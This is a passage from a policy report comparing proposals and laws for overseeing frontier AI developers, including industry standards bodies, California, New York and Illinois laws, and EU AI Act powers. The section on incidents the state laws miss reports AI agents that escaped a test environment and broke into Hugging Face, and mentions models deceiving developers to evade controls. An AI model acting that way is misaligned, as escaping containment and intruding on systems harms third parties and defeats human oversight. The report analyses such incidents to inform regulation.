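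The body would therefore at first have access to information and be able to advise, much like CAISI, and would later gain the power to approve releases. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough for this change. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones.

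There is good reason to wait before making the tests compulsory, since a test that doesn't work would hold up safe models and certify dangerous ones. But developers would help design the early tests, which gives them some influence over when the tests are ready. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests without the developers' help.

In his essay, Hassabis asks only for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Thomas doubts that eminent scientists are the right choice. He thinks the governors' job is to approve rules and settle disputes, which requires judgement,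 political skill and experience of questioning people who don't want to be questioned.

The most far-reaching power the plan would give the body is to coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. The slowdown would cover training and internal research as well as releases, so it would go beyond anything FINRA does. Hassabis does not say who would call it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

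Support came quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. But Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead. Both reactions make sense, because the plan would give companies a more predictable process than the one Anthropic and OpenAI had just been through, but would give the public more protection only if the voluntary stage ended.

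### The Treasury plan and why it stalled

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story, says Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised federal interventions. It was unclear how the body would test models, who would fund it, and how much control the SEC would have.

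The SEC is an odd choice for this job. It has more experience than any other agency in supervising self-regulatory bodies, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Congress has given similar roles to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for the electricity grid and to the Federal Trade Commission for horse racing, although Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to oversee such bodies. The SEC's authority covers securities, so Congress would need to extend it to AI models. Thomas would rather turn CAISI's testing operation into the supervisor and keep it in the Commerce Department.

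By late August, officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if signed, the order could not have made membership compulsory, because only Congress could do that. But the president could have used it to recognize the body, tell agencies to work with it and favor its members when the government bought AI.

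Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seems to have been one of the main obstacles to the plan. He and Trump discussed it by phone in the week of August 17, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A White House official gave a milder account, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The official said that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg argued the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach to AI but did not ask him to drop the plan.

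The two accounts are more similar than they look, because a regulator whose board dislikes regulation will seldom hold back a model. Zuckerberg could therefore have got most of what he wanted through appointments alone. He also had some reason to worry, since a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had done the most to design might well write rules that suited them better than Meta.

David Sacks also turned against the plan. In July he thought it had merit and was better than direct government regulation, but by September he was mocking a system that would leave models "lined up in a queue" for approval. He preferred a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films, and said that Musk agreed.

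American studios may legally release a film without a rating, but they usually get one because many cinemas won't show unrated films. A similar scheme for AI would depend on other companies, perhaps cloud providers or large business customers, refusing to use unrated models. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, observes that by this point the White House was only debating how much self-regulation to have.

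The draft order was still stalled in late September. According to people familiar with the discussions, the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Trump then signed Zuckerberg's accord, which does not set up a common regulator. Jensen Huang, who had promoted the accord, was another reported opponent of the Treasury plan. Neither he nor Zuckerberg had a formal role in the decision, but the outcome suits them both.

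### What a private body may lawfully decide

Congress could revive the Treasury plan and make membership compulsory, but the Constitution limits how much power it can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, judges have since allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry as long as a government agency supervises them.

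The courts still enforce this limit on private regulators. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power, because the Federal Trade Commission could not properly revise the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the agency that power. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the case. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body could not close a business on its own authority.

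The Alpine case matters for AI because refusing a release is also drastic and takes effect at once. If a private body blocked a model and the developer had to wait months for an agency to hear its appeal, a court might see the same problem. A safer design would have the agency confirm each refusal or review it within days. The industry body would then test models and make recommendations, while the government would hold the real veto.

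Who controls the agency therefore matters. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will answer to the White House. Thomas would protect the private body by giving its governors staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. He would also require the supervisor to give reasons when it changes a rule, and let courts settle disputes. These protections would slow a president who wanted to favor one company, but they could not rule out such interference, because the doctrine requires the government to make the final decision.

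Thomas's version would be much stronger than the other plans. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer intended to use them only internally. A separate enforcement staff would audit companies on everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and the supervisor could suspend a model that was already on the market. To keep the private body active, the supervisor could ask it for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the proposed rule was inadequate. All of this would need a statute.

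### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed their talks in mid-September, and OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was "Standards Authority for Frontier AI".

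The fullest summary of that report is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and work out how companies should carry out their existing promises. It would also certify auditors, though probably too late to influence which auditors the companies hire by December 31 under the accord.

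The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests of their own. If the Authority only writes standards, it will depend on other people's access to the models, and a company could satisfy the Authority with an outside tester that the company chose.

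The companies have not announced a board or explained who will appoint one. The working group had discussed well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. Some of the people on the list had not been formally approached.

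These people would give the Authority credibility with both parties and with safety researchers, but appointing them would not settle who was in charge. Even a respected chief executive is in a weak position if the three founding companies can replace the board. Christiano would also be advising on standards for a company whose nonprofit parent he helps govern. FINRA's fixed majority of public governors is better protection than any individual's reputation.

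Funding is also undisclosed, but it will presumably come from the companies, since no government is involved. Membership was still under discussion. The group did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to join the first round of evaluations, but the Authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluating, so its standards could apply to them later.

The Authority probably could not stop a member from releasing a model. The Hong Kong site now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the Authority's standards as voluntary, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers are undefined. If Google wanted to launch a model that had failed the Authority's tests, the Authority could publish the result, withhold a certificate or expel Google, but Google could still sell the model.

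The three companies could make the Authority much stronger by contract. Each could promise to delay any model that failed, to pay a large penalty for breaking that promise, and to accept an outside arbitrator's decision. A court could then enforce the agreement. Nothing reported about the Authority so far includes such terms.

Without one, the Authority may end up resembling the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, funds research and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It does not decide whether a member's model is safe, and members can release whatever they like. The planners want the Authority to have more influence. One person who has worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers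 sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organization.

### Cartels and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the real dispute was over who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

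The concern is fair, because three companies that dominate a market would be writing the test their rivals have to pass. They could require an expensive evaluation that a large company can easily afford, or treat downloadable weights as inherently unsafe, which would hurt Cohere and Meta but not Anthropic. They could do this in good faith, because people easily come to think that the way they already work is the safe way.

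Cohere has its own interest in the matter, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. Hassabis would exempt weaker models, which should include most small developers' products. Thomas suggests that developers elect the industry's governors, so that no company is guaranteed a seat, and that the supervising agency decide which developers count as frontier. The agency should decide this because the classification determines who pays for the rules and who votes on them. The Authority has no supervising agency, so it has no obvious answer to this part of Gomez's complaint.

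It also has a legal problem, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In a 1988 case, steel conduit makers had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, and one of the makers had to pay damages.

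Competitors can usually write technical standards together lawfully if the process is open and the standards have a real technical purpose. Sharing information about dangerous jailbreaks should also carry fairly little antitrust risk. The powers that would make the Authority most effective are riskier. The risk rises if the Authority tells a member to delay a product, and it is highest if members agree to slow down development, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less.

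Government supervision would reduce the antitrust risk. Courts have excused some conduct by securities exchanges and brokers from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it closely. Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination between AI companies. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can protect government-sponsored voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. The White House has advised the three companies to agree among themselves, but that advice doesn't give them this protection.

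### Who should pay for the standards

Industry funding creates a conflict of interest even if nobody intends to form a cartel. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by two former government AI officials and a colleague, treats those agencies as the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

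The comparison is weaker for a body like FINRA. Brokerage firms cannot switch to a more lenient rival because FINRA has none, whereas private verifiers competing for clients would face much the same temptation as the rating agencies. But FINRA's protection comes from compulsory membership. A company that disliked the Authority's findings could leave, and the Authority's staff would know that it might not survive the loss of one of its three founders.

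The Council's proposal would split the work into three parts with different funding. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would get no money from AI companies. Industry money would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be the third part. The proposal also warns that even a public majority can drift towards the industry's point of view as its members' interests change.

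This would remove the most worrying incentive, but someone else would have to pay for the standards, and CAISI's small budget is a bad sign for public funding. Thomas estimates that one good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. He would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass on the cost to everyone who uses AI. No single developer could then threaten to withdraw its contribution. The money would still come from industry, but the body would depend much less on the companies it judged.

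Even with better funding, testers would still need access to the models, which companies now grant one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a very attractive target for spies. Allied governments may not accept standards from an American industry group. And the science of testing is still immature, because models outgrow benchmarks and keep changing after certification.

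### Nuclear peer review and mutual insurance

The American nuclear industry has a private body that works fairly well without FINRA's legal powers. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American operator belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and then rate the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's results, which can be embarrassing.

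INPO can't close a plant, and it gets much of its influence from two other institutions. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, licenses the plants and can shut them down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing report, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The directors took INPO much more seriously once the plant was losing money every day.

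| | Who pays | Membership | Government's role | If a member ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | Compulsory | SEC supervises | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Voluntary, but insurance depends on it | Separate agency can close plants | Poor ratings, higher premiums, pressure from peers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Voluntary | None | No formal penalty |
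| Hassabis plan | Mostly AI companies | Voluntary at first | Federal oversight, agency unspecified | No penalty at first, later no access to the US market |
| Treasury plan | Unclear | Unclear | SEC would supervise | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undisclosed | Under discussion | None planned | Undefined |

AI companies have one of the motives that made INPO work. Nuclear operators knew that another accident at anyone's plant could end the whole industry, and a catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring harsh laws for all AI companies. But electric utilities mostly serve different regions, so they have little to lose by showing one another how they run a reactor. Google's engineers could not inspect OpenAI's unreleased model without learning things that OpenAI would strongly want to keep from a competitor. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent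 staff who would not return to jobs at rival companies.

Mutual insurance could give such a body more influence over its members. In a mutual, the customers own the insurer, so each helps pay for the others' accidents. American nuclear operators also share losses under a federal law. If one reactor has a severe accident, the law can require the owners of all the others to contribute more than $100 million per reactor. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected strictly.

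Frontier developers could set up a similar insurer. Its inspectors would examine a model before release and raise the premium if the safeguards were weak. If the law required insurance for every frontier release, the insurer could block a release by refusing to cover it. The people making that decision would lose money if they were too lenient, whereas FINRA's governors have no comparable stake in their decisions.

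Liability law would have to be clearer first, though. A company has little reason to buy insurance unless it expects to be liable for the harm its models do, and courts have barely begun to work out when a developer is liable. Insurers also have almost no record of past losses to use in setting prices. The mutual would have about five members, so one bad year could bankrupt it, and the members could use high premiums to keep out a newcomer, which raises Gomez's complaint again.

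A mutual would not be able to cover the largest risks in any case. The nuclear companies' combined fund covers about $16 billion of damage from one accident, after which Congress has to decide who pays. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses disasters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A mutual might price the risk of a cyberattack on a hospital chain well, but five companies could not afford the premiums needed to cover a pandemic.

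## Laws in force: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California can sue a developer that breaks the safety framework it has published under SB 53, whereas outsiders can do little except complain when a developer breaks a voluntary promise. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which start to apply in January 2027. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require a company to take a model off the EU market.

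### What the three states require

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to use the same core template for a frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer could hardly avoid these laws by staying out of all three.

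California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights and how it reviews risks when deciding on a release. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

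The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part in them. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it left out and why.

The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

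The New York and Illinois laws repeat most of California's, often word for word. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. They differ mainly in reporting, penalties and dates.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates |
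| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Protection for employees who report problems | Yes, for safety staff | None in this law | Yes, for safety staff | Under a general EU directive |
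| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration, January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit | August 2, 2025 for the duties, August 2, 2026 for the Commission's powers |
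| Can an official stop a release? | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

New York and Illinois come closest to controlling releases. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to a license. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and a contact person, and neither law allows officials to reject it because they think a model is dangerous. The penalty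 for not filing is $1,000 a day.

A state's attorney general might be able to use general business law to ask a court to order a company to follow its framework. If the company had promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, the order could delay a launch. But none of the three AI laws provides for such orders. The attorney general would also have to learn of the breach before the launch, when most of the evidence is still inside the company.

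### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to pay proportionate shares of the full cost of the office that administers it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill contained this charge. Illinois has a similar charge.

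New York's office is industry-funded, but developers can put much less pressure on it than on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The state decides how much developers pay, a developer can't stop paying without breaking the law, and the staff work for the Department of Financial Services. Developers that dislike the office would have to persuade the legislature to weaken it.

The office can also write rules, which could include new reporting and publication requirements, such as asking for more information after an incident. This is more flexible than California's arrangement, although a rule setting a maximum level of risk would probably go beyond what the law allows.

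Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. New York and California each considered requiring one but dropped the proposal. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including the duty to follow their own frameworks.

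The Illinois rules fill two of the gaps in the White House accord. The auditor must have unredacted access to all the material it reasonably needs, though the company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

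The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and a bad report does not delay a release. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI safety. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework should pass more easily. The most useful part of the report may be its required assessment of whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which outsiders have found very hard to judge from the frameworks.

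### Employees who report problems

An attorney general will often need an insider to reveal that a company has broken its framework. California protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share the complaints with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a complaint contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

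These whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the amendments for narrowing eligibility.

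Employees outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53, so calling their protection an "illusion" is too strong. The more serious gap is for dangers that break no law. If a company has promised little, one of these employees could see something alarming and have no violation to report.

Illinois gives the same narrow group similar rights, but without California's special burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. The original bill did, and CSIS considers its removal a missed opportunity. The removal may matter less because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

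### Incidents and models the state laws miss

California's SB 53 did not cover the first well-known case of AI agents attacking another company. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the thresholds are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents hurt no one when they broke into Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

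A fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, but an escape does not necessarily involve deception, and the company itself first judges whether to file a report.

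Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have covered more incidents, but late amendments limited some kinds to those that cause harm, according to the Assembly analysis. The change spares the state many trivial reports, but it also leaves out some near misses, which are often the best warning of a worse accident. New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition, so OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in under their laws either, despite their shorter deadlines.

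The threshold of 10^26 operations may be an even bigger problem. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less computing power than this. The state laws would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report or disclose an incident for those models. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

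Computing power seemed a sensible measure because a developer knows it before training ends and a small company is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, and a law loses much of its purpose if the leading models can fall outside it. Companies can voluntarily apply their frameworks to smaller models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition, and the legislature would then have to make any change.

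The employee protections cover dangers from any general-purpose model at a company that counts as a frontier developer, so they would protect a safety researcher who reported a problem with a smaller model even if the company had no duty to report it.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate models that use less computing power. CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds.

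Under the Act, the company that provides such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notice can therefore be due during training, long before a release.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out what the office can do:

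- **Demand information:** it can require a company to hand over documents about a model and its testing.
- **Evaluate the model:** if the documents are not enough, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The company may have to provide access to the source code.
- **Require changes:** it can tell the company to comply with the Act. It can also require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern.
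- **Remove the model:** it can require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The Act describes the last two powers as "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million or $3 million that an American state could seek for one violation.

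The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand new safeguards, but does not explicitly require one before the Commission demands the withdrawal of a model. The Commission only has to find the withdrawal "necessary and appropriate". It would still want good evidence, because the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also talk to the company first and make any safety commitments it offers legally binding. This would probably be the usual outcome, and it gives the EU its own way to enforce a company's promises.

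A company may launch a model without waiting for the European Commission's approval, and the AI Office may not receive the full safety report until the launch. Removing a model from Europe would not stop its use elsewhere. It would also be politically difficult, because European businesses would lose a tool they relied on and the US government would probably object to action against an American company.

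The EU AI Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice with more detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Code goes further than the American laws in several places. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that companies thought this requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on technical risks, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

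The Code also defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit these categories much better than California's.

The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not use the powers above until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply with the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not include a delay to the powers over general-purpose models.

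### Enforcement so far

These laws have had little enforcement to judge them by. New York and Illinois have not started enforcing theirs. The EU's AI Office has had its powers for four months, which is too short for a contested case to go from a first document request through an evaluation and a decision to a court ruling.

California has had almost a year to enforce SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability program in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But the investigation he described then was about sexual images that xAI's Grok had made of people without their consent, which are a serious harm but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

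Outsiders will find it hard to follow what the state does with the information it receives. Incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' complaints are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an annual report of anonymous, combined figures, which may give the number of incidents but will not name the companies involved.

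### Can a company comply by promising little?

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could set a very high capability threshold, promise "appropriate" safeguards above it and easily keep that promise. The law may encourage this, because the state can fine a company for breaking a demanding promise but not for replacing it with a weaker one.

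There are already signs of this. OpenAI keeps its more ambitious promises in its voluntary framework, and xAI dropped its numerical limit six months after SB 53 took effect. Neither company has said it was trying to avoid fines, and xAI may have had other reasons, but both decisions reduced what California could enforce.

Even a modest promise is arguably worth more when someone can enforce it. xAI faced no legal penalty when it broke its new safety policy in 2025. If a large developer broke its own policy today with a model above the computing threshold, the attorney general could sue. The developer could also be fined for falsely claiming to have followed its framework, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

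Publication also helps because it allows comparisons like the one by Stelling and colleagues. A company that removes a safeguard must now explain the change within 30 days. New York requires somewhat more than California because its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A developer operating in both states will probably write one document that meets New York's stricter standard.

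The case for comparison is stronger than the case for enforcement. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. The maximum was $10 million until the late amendments, according to the Assembly analysis, and even that would have been small for OpenAI or Google. A court might count several violations in one launch, but a company under pressure from a rival could still decide that the fine was worth paying. It would probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits from investors who had relied on its safety claims.

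The objection applies much less to Europe, where a company must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its own framework promises, so a weak framework is not a defense. The harder problem is deciding how much risk reduction is enough. The Code leaves much of that decision to the company at first, but the AI Office can disagree, test the model and demand more.

On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, argues that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another, SB 27, would cap how much computing power developers can spend on AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research, so the state could eventually limit how fast capabilities grow. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)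 notes that a draft federal law could block some of these proposals by overriding state laws on AI model development for three years.

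## Proposals for a federal agency that can block a release

No American statute gives a federal official the job of approving AI models, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls to take Fable 5 offline. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create that job: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

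These proposals are unlikely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which should help, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

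### The three bills

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What triggers a review | In the July version, a regular assessment at least every six months | A planned release | A planned release or internal deployment |
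| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator's approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can block it | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |

FRONTIER has changed the most. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. Trahan later revised it without him, although she says they are still talking. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), made an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for most of the work. This official would license private "independent verification organizations", and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

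The verifier would judge whether a company's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, for both released models and those used internally. It would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first. Only the Commerce Secretary, not the verifier, could stop a launch, by issuing an emergency order. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that such an order could also cover a model used only inside the company.

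According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the July bill would let the Secretary issue an order if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definitions make this standard lower than the phrase suggests. A catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material", and the casualty and damage thresholds are the same as in the state laws. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The Secretary would therefore have to show that a serious risk existed now, which is much easier than showing that a disaster was about to happen.

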